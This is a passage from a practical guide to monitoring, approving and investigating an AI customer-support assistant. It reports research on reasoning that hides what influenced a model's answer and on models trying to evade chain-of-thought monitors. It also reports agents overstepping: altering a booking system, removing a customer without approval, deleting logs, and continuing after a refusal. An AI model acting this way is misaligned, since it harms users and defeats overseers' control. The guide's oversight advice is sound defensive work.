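| Update to the database or ticket software | A field changes meaning, or a row rule stops working | Forbidden actions, account comparisons and a sample of tasks |
| New reviewer or marking rules | Scores change although the assistant hasn't | A fixed set of old replies, marked again |

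IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to instructions and a full one for model updates. The lighter review still calls for care because, according to Song, a correction for one case in a long set of instructions routinely breaks another. The distributor can reasonably skip the meeting for a small edit, but the integrator should still run automated tests because they take so little effort.

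Pinning means that the integrator's software requests a particular version of the model by name instead of the latest one. The vendor's next release then doesn't reach customers until the integrator has tested it. Pinning also makes faults easier to trace, because a sudden change in results probably has a cause other than a new model version.

Pinning a model version stops working when the vendor retires that version. The integrator has to move to a new version by the retirement date and can't go back if it performs badly, so testing should start when the retirement notice arrives. Even while a version is pinned, the vendor may change filters or other software around the model, and some ready-made assistants don't let customers choose a version at all. Running a small, fixed set of tickets every night can reveal unannounced changes.

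The integrator should run the old version and its replacement on the same tickets and compare each type of failure separately. Song describes a hypothetical release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would accept this release when it ought to reject it.

### The distributor's release decision

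Before testing begins, the distributor's managers agree on which results they will accept. Under a hypothetical rule from Zhao, a support assistant that answers billing questions would be released only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. At 2,000 tickets a day, that would allow up to 50 serious failures daily. The finance department wants a stricter upper bound of 1 in 2,000 for unjustified refunds.

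The engineer sends 80 forbidden requests directly to the company's systems, which refuse 78. The other two succeed because the daily refund limit resets whenever the payment system restarts. An administrator fixes this, and the systems then refuse all 80. No marker phrase appears in any test. Support staff read 400 of the assistant's replies and find 12 wrong, compared with 14 of 400 older replies by employees, so the assistant appears to be about as accurate as the staff.

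In the refund test, the assistant handles 6,000 tickets drawn at random from the past year and issues one refund that the policy doesn't allow. The upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 1,265, which misses the target. The managers decide to let the assistant answer customers but only draft refunds, which an employee must approve. The engineer can correct the fault and try again with 6,000 different tickets, since reusing the old ones would mainly show that the known error is gone.

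The head of customer service signs the release. The head of IT signs for the logins and permissions, and the finance department signs for the refund limits. The engineer signs only the test record, which confirms what the tests covered and found. Song divides the work similarly, with a business owner approving the intended behavior and an engineering lead maintaining the tests. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer outside assessors because people who check their own system have a conflict of interest. If the distributor can't afford an outside assessor, a support employee can at least choose some of the test tickets without telling the engineer.

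For the first two weeks, the assistant handles one ticket in ten, in line with IMDA's advice to release agents gradually. The signed release lists the model version, the instructions, the tools and the date of the document index. If a later release goes wrong, the engineer should restore all four together, because nobody will have tested the old instructions with the new tools.

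## What an integrator can and cannot see once the system runs

Three weeks after the release, a customer phones the distributor to complain that the assistant's reply about a late delivery contained a stranger's address. The engineer wants to know what the customer wrote, which records the assistant read, what it requested from the database and what it sent the customer. This information is spread across several systems, some of which other people control, and some of it exists only if the engineer arranged to save it before the complaint.

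### The records one ticket leaves

This usually applies to an assistant that an integrator has built on a vendor's model. Settings and contracts change the periods, and the law may require longer or shorter ones.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Does the integrator get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | The company, in its ticket system | As long as the company keeps tickets | Yes |
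| Retrieved documents | Nobody, unless the connecting software saves a list | As long as the integrator chooses | Only by building the log |
| Model's output | The connecting software, and sometimes the vendor | The integrator's choice; often up to 30 days at the vendor | Yes for the company's copy, often no for the vendor's |
| Tool calls | The connecting software, and any outside company that runs a tool | The integrator's choice; the outside company's policy | Yes, except for what happens inside an outside tool |
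| Database queries | The database administrator | Often days or weeks, if logging is on | On request |
| Resulting changes | The payment or order system | Often years | On request |

The ticket alone doesn't show what the model received, because the connecting software adds other text and may shorten a long ticket. The integrator should therefore save the full text of each call to the model, or the version numbers needed to rebuild it.

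Retrieved documents are the easiest record to lose. If the assistant reads a passage of the returns policy on Friday and someone updates the policy on Monday, the index no longer holds the passage it read. The reply is a poor substitute for that record because, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, agents with more autonomy retrieve more than they return. They also note that what an agent writes to its memory in one session can appear in a different user's session. If the assistant has this kind of memory, the log should include every entry it writes.

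Integrators can sometimes see only part of a tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. If the assistant checks a parcel through a courier's tool, the distributor can log the question and the answer, but only the courier knows what happened in between. OpenAI also tells customers that outside tool servers keep the data they receive under their own retention policies.

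Investigating the complaint about the address depends on the database log, because the assistant only read data and didn't change any. Many databases keep a history of changes but don't record every read unless an administrator turns on read logging, because it takes storage and can slow the system. The payment system's records will probably last longest, but a refund entry shows the amount, date and login, not the reason for the refund.

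### What four vendors offer

Which records a vendor can supply depends largely on how the company bought the model. With a ready-made assistant, the vendor runs the search and the tools as well as the model, so it can offer records of all three. If the integrator's software calls the model through an API, the vendor receives only what that software sends.

Anthropic's Compliance API, which retrieves records of how an organization uses Claude, shows the difference. Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve chats and transcripts of many work sessions, including tool calls and their results. For software that signs in with an API key, as the distributor's assistant would, the service doesn't include prompts or responses, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*. The distributor could retrieve only the Activity Feed, a six-year record of administrative and similar events.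 Recording starts when someone enables the service, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that earlier activity isn't added later.

The vendor may not have the text either. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep API prompts and responses by default, except with its most capable models, where it keeps them for 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* instead describes automatic deletion within 30 days. Either way, the engineer needs a separate copy.

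OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own rules. Its Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default, and the customer's software can retrieve them. A company approved for zero data retention cannot use this storage, because OpenAI ignores its requests to store responses. This protects customers' privacy and makes the company's own log more important.

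Google's Gemini Enterprise is a ready-made assistant that can search company data. Its usage logs include the names of retrieved documents, but Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* explains that a placeholder replaces the text of prompts and responses unless an administrator turns on a separate setting. IT Brief New Zealand reports that logs of what users read and write during chats are also off by default. Integrators who instead call models through Google's cloud can have it save samples of requests and responses to a table that the customer controls. These samples can help estimate error rates, but they may not include a conversation that a customer complains about.

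Microsoft automatically records who used its Copilot assistants, when, which files the assistant accessed and which model version it used. It also records whether its software detected a prompt injection in a file. Each audit entry identifies messages by number but doesn't contain their text. The entries last up to 180 days, or 365 with the more expensive E5 license, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, an integrator using Copilot Studio, the low-code tool, can't see the agent's intermediate searches or the sources it discarded. The standard records therefore won't show whether a reply is wrong because the agent found the right document and discarded it.

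At most companies, the integrator can't turn on these logs alone. Google requires one administrator role to turn on logging and another to read the logs. For Claude Enterprise, the primary owner of the company's account enables Anthropic's Compliance API and creates the keys that give full access. The distributor's engineer should ask the head of IT for this access before the release, because a log started after an incident won't include it.

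### Finding the request behind a query

The attribution gap arises because the database log records the application's login, but not the person, ticket or instruction behind a query. For example, the log might show that the login "svc-support" read the record for customer 48,113 at 10:14:07. If the assistant shares that login with the website and a stock report, the entry doesn't even show which program ran the query.

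A separate service account for the assistant, as in the distributor's permission table, identifies the program but not the run. The engineer could try to match times, but in a busy hour with 300 tickets and 30 seconds per run, an average of two or three runs are in progress at any moment. That leaves as many possible tickets, or more if the two systems' clocks disagree.

A few extra fields solve this.

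| Field | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | Which searches, queries and actions belong together | R-90417 |
| Trigger | What started the run | Ticket 58,214 |
| Person served | Whose request it was, and how the software checked | Customer 48,113, signed in through the portal |
| Agent and release | Which instructions, tools and model were active | Support assistant, release 3 |
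| Tool call number | Which step of the run caused the query | Call 2, order lookup |
| Login | Whose permissions the query used | The assistant's service account |
| Approver | Who accepted an action that needed approval | Support employee 31, or none |

The run number has to reach every system. The connecting software can attach it to each database query as a comment or label and put it in the reference field of each refund. If an old order system has no place for the number, the small program in front of that system can log it next to each query. Ordinary software should write the number, because a model could copy the wrong one or follow an instruction in a ticket to use another.

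Microsoft's *Agent observability* covers the records that developers must send to its service for managing agents. These records include several of these fields, such as the caller, the agent, the conversation and the tool call, and a trace number links the steps. For agents from other companies, Microsoft receives only what the developer chooses to send, so if an integrator leaves out the caller, it will also be missing from Microsoft's dashboard.

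Automatic logging also has gaps. Copilot Studio identifies the user only when the agent acts on that user's behalf, and Microsoft captures this data only when the user is signed in. It doesn't log agents whose names are longer than 42 characters, so an agent called "Customer service refunds and returns assistant", which has 46, would leave none of these records. The integrator should therefore test each new connection and check that the test appears in the log.

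A complete log entry doesn't prove that the action was legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who takes over a procurement agent and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The audit log looks normal, which delays detection. The directorate also describes an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a user asks it to "clean up", and it recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs. At the distributor, the connecting software should send log entries to a store that neither the assistant nor its service account can change.

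### What no log will show

The integrator can't see what data the vendor used to train the model or which behavior the vendor rewarded. If the assistant offers refunds to angry customers more readily than to polite ones, the logs can show the pattern but not its cause. The distributor can tighten the instructions or restrict the tool, but only the vendor can change the training.

An integrator can see some of the vendor's changes. The connecting software can save the model name returned with every response, which shows a change of version but not a new filter around the same version, so the nightly test tickets remain useful. In a ready-made assistant, even the model name can be missing. Google Cloud leaves that field empty when a specialized agent handles a request alone, and when the main assistant does some of the work, the field doesn't show which model the specialized agent used.

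Vendors can also change what they record. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as one that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Anthropic announced the change, but an integrator who had promised customers that the vendor kept no copy could not use these models without breaking that promise.

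The connection's logs don't record AI use outside it, such as someone pasting the assistant's draft into a personal chatbot. Even Claude Enterprise transcripts don't capture activity on an employee's computer that never reaches Anthropic, or coding sessions that run through another cloud company. The inventory of unapproved AI has to cover these cases.

### How far to trust the model's explanation

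Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but an integrator investigating a mistake usually can't read it in full. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. The model's short notes between tool calls are also blank by default, according to Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, so an integrator has to change a setting to log them. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries for some models.

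Seeing a model's full reasoning would help, but it isn't a reliable account of what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, evidently because of it, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now, and the questions were easier to answer without written reasoning than many office tasks are, so the percentages may not apply to a current support assistant. But the result shows that plausible reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

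A model's written reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) tested models on harmful tasks hard enough to require several steps. The models had difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they got substantial help. Reasoning may therefore explain a long sequence of database queries better than a quick decision to grant a refund. But the integrator will probably have only a summary of that reasoning, which can omit things too.

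An explanation that the model gives afterwards, such as the "confession" at PocketOS, is weaker evidence than the other records, so the engineer should treat it as a lead to check against them. If the assistant says it granted a refund because a photograph showed broken tiles, but the tool log shows that it never opened the photograph, the explanation is wrong. If the log shows that it did, the explanation may be right, but the log can't prove that the photograph was the reason for the refund. Rerunning the ticket may not help either, because the same prompt can lead to a different action.

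### Forty-one alerts a day

Someone still has to review the records, even when they are good. Suppose one of the distributor's 2,000 daily runs does harm, and software that flags suspicious runs, called a detector, catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (both rates are invented). Each day, the detector will flag about 40 of the 1,999 harmless runs and an average of 0.9 harmful ones. Only about one alert in 45 will be for a harmful run, and checking all 41 or so at six minutes each will take about four hours.

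Most alerts are false because harmless runs are much more common than harmful ones. If a harmful run happened once a month instead of once a day, the engineer would spend about 120 hours a month checking 1,200 alerts to have a 90% chance of catching it. After weeks of false alarms, the engineer may also dismiss the real one.

Reading runs at random is far worse at catching a particular harmful run. A random sample of 100 out of 2,000 runs has a 5% chance of including it, and reading the sample takes ten hours at six minutes per run. Random reading is useful for finding faults the detector wasn't designed to catch. If the assistant quotes an outdated delivery time in 1% of its replies, there is a 63% chance that 100 random runs include at least one example. The detector might never flag any of them, and nobody can tell from its alerts what it missed.

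A stricter setting can make the work manageable. If it catches only 60% of harmful runs but wrongly flags just 0.2% of harmless ones, the engineer gets fewer than five alerts a day and can check them in under half an hour. The distributor misses an average of 0.3 more harmful runs a day but saves more than three and a half hours of checking. That tradeoff is reasonable if the typical harm is a wrong delivery date, but not if it is a leak of someone's bank details.

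Exact rules are better than a detector wherever the company can state what should never happen. The connecting software can raise an alert whenever a query's customer number differs from the one on the ticket, which should produce hardly any false alarms. This rule might miss the stranger's address, because the two numbers would agree if the ticket software had matched the ticket to the wrong customer. A second rule could catch that error by comparing the sender's email address with the one on the customer's record, but it would raise a false alarm when a customer writes from a new address.

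### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read all 2,000 runs each day, which would take a person 200 hours. It can also judge things that are hard to put in a rule, such as whether a reply promises a refund that the policy excludes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, and an integrator can review finished runs the same way.

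False alarms can cost the distributor much more than the vendor's charge for reviews. At one cent per review, another invented figure, that charge would be €20 a day. The second reviewer in Jing and colleagues' permission test blocked some lawful requests, and a reviewer that wrongly flagged the distributor's tickets at the same rate would raise more than 400 false alerts a day.

A reviewer may be more useful for sorting existing alerts. Suppose it reads the 41 daily alerts, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. The engineer then has about five alerts to check, but the system catches 81% of harmful runs instead of 90%. The dismissed alerts should stay in the log so that the engineer can sample them.

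The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose the returns policy allows "30 days" without saying whether they run from the order or the delivery, and both models choose the wrong reading. If this causes ten of the assistant's 20 wrong replies in a day, the reviewer will approve those ten. Even if it catches 90% of the other ten, it finds only nine of the 20. It would have scored much better on a test with obvious planted mistakes.

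Choosing another vendor's model may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors overlapped strongly among the more accurate models, even across companies. These were test questions, so the rate for support tickets could differ. A second vendor would also receive the distributor's customer data.

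The same ticket may also mislead both models, for example if a customer falsely claims that the finance department has already checked the refund. The integrator can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the order and payment entries straight from the company's systems, along with the policy. It is probably best to leave out the assistant's explanation, which could lead the reviewer to the same mistake. A support employee should still read some of the runs the reviewer approved.

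### Logs contain people's data

A complete log of the support assistant would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, some of which mention illness or money trouble. It would also show when each support employee was working, what they asked and how often they changed the assistant's drafts. The log can therefore become one of the company's most sensitive data collections, and someone who stole it would have customers' private information without needing access to the customer database. The chat messages exposed at McKinsey show how much such a collection can hold.

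The distributor can reduce the danger by keeping two logs. The event log contains the fields that link a query to its run, without any message text, and might be kept for a year. The text log contains prompts, passages and replies, and might be kept for 60 days, or longer for a particular run needed in an investigation. A customer who complains after three months would then get a less complete answer, because the event log shows which records the assistant read but not the wording of its reply.

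Few people need the text, so access could be limited to the engineer and one support manager, and the log store should record each time they open it. Anthropic similarly records calls to its Compliance API in the Activity Feed. Microsoft goes further and redacts sensitive data in messages and tool details from Copilot Studio before administrators see them. Redaction protects customers, but it may remove the address that an investigator is looking for.

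The company should tell staff what the log records and who can read it, and promise not to use the log to rank their performance. Otherwise employees have a reason to go back to personal accounts. The company should also check how long the vendor keeps its copy, because deletion schedules have exceptions. For example, OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

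### A plan for one engineer

The distributor's engineer has other work and can't spend half of each day on alerts. The following plan takes about seven hours a week, assuming a strict detector setting and exact rules for the most serious faults.

| When | What the engineer does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At any hour | Responds to automatic alerts for a customer number that doesn't match, a marker phrase in a reply, a blocked request or a log that has stopped | Rarely needed |
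| Each working day | Checks about five alerts from the detector | 30 minutes |
| Each working day | Reads five runs chosen at random, including ones with no alert | 30 minutes |
| Each week | Picks one customer lookup and one refund from the company's systems and traces each back to its ticket | 45 minutes |
| Each week | Compares the number of tickets handled with the number of runs in the log, and looks for new model names | 15 minutes |
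| Each month | Sends 20 harmful test runs through a copy of the system and counts how many raise an alert | 2 hours |
| Each month | Reads the vendor's notices and confirms that old log text has gone | 1 hour |

The weekly trace is worth doing because it starts from the database and the payment system, as an investigation of a real complaint would. An engineer who can't find the ticket behind a refund on a quiet day is unlikely to find it during an incident. Counting the runs catches a different fault, in which part of the log has stopped without an error message.

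An engineer who reads five random runs a day checks about 105 a month. If none contains a serious mistake, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% of runs with serious mistakes, or 57 a day. The sample is too small to show that the system is safe, but it would expose a common fault within weeks. A support employee could read another five runs a day and would probably recognize a wrong answer about deliveries sooner than the engineer.

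The monthly test also gives only a rough figure. If the detector catches 18 of the 20 harmful runs, its true rate for runs like these could be from about 68% to 99%. The engineer should vary the cases each month and include any fault that a customer reported first, so the next set should include the stranger's address.

The plan also doesn't cover evenings, weekends or the engineer's holidays, when tickets still arrive, so automatic alerts should also go to a second person. That person needs to know which alerts are urgent and how to reach someone who can investigate, but doesn't need to understand the detector.

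## Approving actions, stopping the system and reporting

A support employee has to approve every refund the assistant drafts because it missed the finance department's target in testing. Approval can stop an action before it does harm, while most of the engineer's monitoring finds problems afterwards. But staff can't approve everything, so the distributor has to choose which actions need approval.

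### Which actions need approval

As with the assistant's permissions, whether an action needs approval depends mainly on whether the company can undo it and how much harm the action could do before anyone notices. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and couldn't reverse the removal.

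If the company required approval for everything it can't undo, staff would have too much to review. IMDA counts sending communications and making payments as irreversible, so staff would have to approve all 2,000 of the assistant's daily replies. At two minutes each, that would take 67 hours, mostly spent checking delivery times and return addresses. An action that the company can undo may also do more damage than one it can't. If an agent lowered the reorder level for a popular tile, anyone could raise it again, but the distributor might not notice until the shelves were empty.

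In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by the company's customers and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The irreversible share would be much higher in customer service, where almost every run ends with a message that nobody can take back.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. The table applies this to the distributor. The last three rows concern other agents the company might build, because the support assistant has no tools for those actions.

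| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm before anyone notices | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with general information | No, but it can send a correction | Small | Allow, and check a sample |
| Refund up to €100 | Sometimes | Limited by the payment system's ceilings | Allow once the assistant passes its refund test |
| Refund above €100 | Sometimes | Larger for each mistake | Ask a person |
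| Change a reorder level | Yes | Weeks of lost sales | Ask a person |
| Email all customers | No | Large within minutes | Ask a person |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | Large | Block |

### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently push back when they have something substantial to judge.

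Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some still supervised it, by interrupting instead of approving each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information.

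Experiments give a better idea of what reviewers miss, because the researchers know which cases are bad. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent for its study of permission requests, and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task, for example by reading private messages.

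Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants code from an agent, some of which had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed how well students spotted cancerous cells in images. The task involved no AI but posed the same problem of finding rare bad cases among many good ones.

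| Experiment | How common bad cases were | Bad cases that people let through |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 55% with an ordinary prompt |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 40% when people approved each action |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks had a hidden defect | 61% |
| Epping and colleagues | 1 in 10 images | 51% |
| Anthropic | 1 request per session | 86% |

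The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and the company published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline within sessions is more worrying for an employee with many requests to approve. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

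People also miss a larger share of bad cases when such cases are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Reviewers would therefore probably do worse at the distributor, where nearly every proposed refund is justified, than in experiments where a third or half of the cases are bad.

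Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

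Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

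Other studies of experts are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That share would be higher if it counted only assessments where the advice was wrong. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. The distributor should therefore assign refund approvals to support employees who know the refund policy, rather than to the engineer.

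### What helps reviewers

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing looks wrong in an ordinary approval prompt, because it shows a permitted tool and an approved recipient. When reviewers also saw the exact details of each request, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 32.5%. They fell further, to 24.2%, when the prompt also stated the consequence, in this case that the file contained raw invoice rows.

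The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, since the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Decisions also took longer with the fuller displays, with a median of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the stated consequence, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies at Microsoft. In the last one, 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a new display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A company should judge an approval screen by the errors people catch with it, not by how fast or comfortable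 it is to use.

For a refund, the screen should show the order, the amount, the customer's photograph, the relevant policy clause and any earlier refunds, all taken directly from the company's systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable, so the screen should also show whether the company could recover the money. The payment system should then pay only the amount the employee approved, to the customer shown on the screen.

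Refusing should be at least as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the distributor asks for a written reason only when an employee rejects a refund, it will encourage approvals. IMDA suggests requiring a justification before either decision when the stakes are high. A refusal should also end the run and pass the ticket to a person. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach.

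Reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee closer attention. Yan let one group set standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. This cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked less overreach than people who decided every action. A standing rule saves a reviewer's attention only if it allows or blocks an action outright. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and, when asked, approved 67% of the excessive actions.

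Planted test cases can keep reviewers alert. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra cases with known targets and showed them the answer afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted cases matched the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people screen each image.

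Adding reviewers can raise the miss rate. In Epping and colleagues' data, when 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate because the average person already missed more than half. In a separate field experiment, people missed fewer rare cases when half, rather than a fifth, of the practice images they got feedback on were positive.

The distributor could plant five unjustified refunds a week among the real ones, varied to resemble faults it has already seen, and have software cancel any that an employee approves. The employee should see the result straight away. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice may explain some of the gain. Planted refunds also help measure employees' performance. IMDA recommends tracking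 how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, but even a careful employee will rarely override the agent if almost every refund is justified.

### Two hundred refunds a day

If 10% of the 2,000 daily runs propose a refund, staff have 200 proposals to review. At two minutes each, this takes 6.7 hours a day, close to a full-time job. At the refund test's rate of one unjustified refund per 6,000 tickets, staff would see one every three days. Over those three days, they would spend 20 hours reviewing 600 proposals. An employee who catches half of the unjustified refunds therefore spends 40 hours on review for each one caught, usually to save less than €100.

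The true error rate could be higher. At the test's upper bound of 1 in 1,265 tickets, there would be about 1.6 unjustified refunds a day, and catching each one would take about eight hours of review. Reviewing everything makes sense until the assistant's second test, but it is a poor permanent arrangement.

Suppose a tenth of refunds exceed €100. Reviewing only these 20 refunds takes 40 minutes a day. The company then accepts that 180 smaller refunds go out unchecked. At the upper bound, ordinary errors among these would cost less than €160 a day. A new fault or a successful trick could cost much more, up to the payment system's daily ceiling of €3,000.

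That ceiling may be too low for this plan. If the smaller refunds average €40, they add up to €7,200 a day. The assistant would reach the ceiling after 75 of them, and the other 105 would need 3.5 hours of approvals. The finance department could raise the ceiling to €8,000, but if it checks the refund total only once a week, a fault that reached the ceiling every day could cost €56,000 before anyone noticed. A daily check would reduce that to about €8,000. The finance department should make this decision because it is responsible for the money.

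People can also get around a fixed threshold by staying below it. A customer who learns that refunds up to €100 go through automatically may ask for €90 three times. The software should add up each customer's refunds over, say, 90 days and send the next one to a person once the total passes €100. Staff should review ten randomly chosen smaller refunds each day, which takes 20 minutes.

How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A company that changes models should therefore reassess how much review it needs, even if accuracy stays the same.

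IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. For example, a customer who asks for a €400 refund at night can get a message that someone will decide in the morning.

### What to do in an incident

In the earlier example, a customer received a stranger's address. At 11:30 on Tuesday, the engineer finds that the ticket software gave the assistant the wrong customer number, which the assistant then looked up. An update on Monday probably caused the error, so other customers may be affected. The engineer should tell the head of IT straight away and then take the following steps.

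**To suspend the connection**, the engineer turns off the trigger so that new tickets don't start runs, stops the runs in progress and sends waiting tickets to the support staff. Servers and log stores should stay on and intact, because wiping or reinstalling them could destroy evidence.

**An engineer who stops the model should also have its credentials revoked.** The database checks the login, not whether a model is using it, so a queued job, a forgotten copy of the software or, as with Drift, a thief with a stolen token could still reach the data. Revoking the credentials means disabling the service account, canceling tokens already issued and withdrawing the right to renew them. If there is any sign of an intrusion, the company should also replace its key to the vendor's model and any keys to outside tools.

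Disabling the account is better than deleting it, since deletion can make old log entries harder to interpret. The engineer should then try a lookup with the old credentials and confirm that the database rejects it. Disabling a separate service account affects only the assistant, so people would hesitate less than they would with a shared login.

Automatic deletion of logs continues during an incident unless someone stops it. The database log may last only a few days, so the engineer should copy it first, then the connecting software's logs and any the vendor still holds. The engineer should also save the instructions, model version and document index that were in use, and record who does what from then on, and when.

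To find out which customers were affected, the engineer lists every customer record the service account has read since Monday's update and compares the email address in each one with the sender's. Suppose the addresses don't match in 140 cases. Staff read the assistant's replies in those cases and find another customer's details in 90 of them. The other 50 either went to customers writing from a new address or contained no personal details. Without logs of what the account read, the distributor might have to treat every customer the assistant served since Monday as affected.

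**Restoring the data and the service.** An administrator reverses the update, and the finance department corrects three refunds that staff had approved against the wrong orders. If an agent has changed or deleted records, the company needs a backup that the agent's credentials couldn't access. Before the restart, the engineer repeats the tests of forbidden actions and customer matching, and issues new credentials. The managers who signed the original release also sign the restart, and the assistant handles one ticket in ten at first.

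Notifying the people who must know can't wait for the other steps, because some legal deadlines start as soon as the company becomes aware of the problem.

### Reporting deadlines

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Sending someone's address to a stranger is a breach even if nobody broke in. If the distributor became aware at 11:30 on Tuesday, its deadline is 11:30 on Friday. It can report what it knows and add details later, but it has to explain any delay beyond 72 hours. An engineer who spends three days confirming the breach before telling anyone may use up all of that time.

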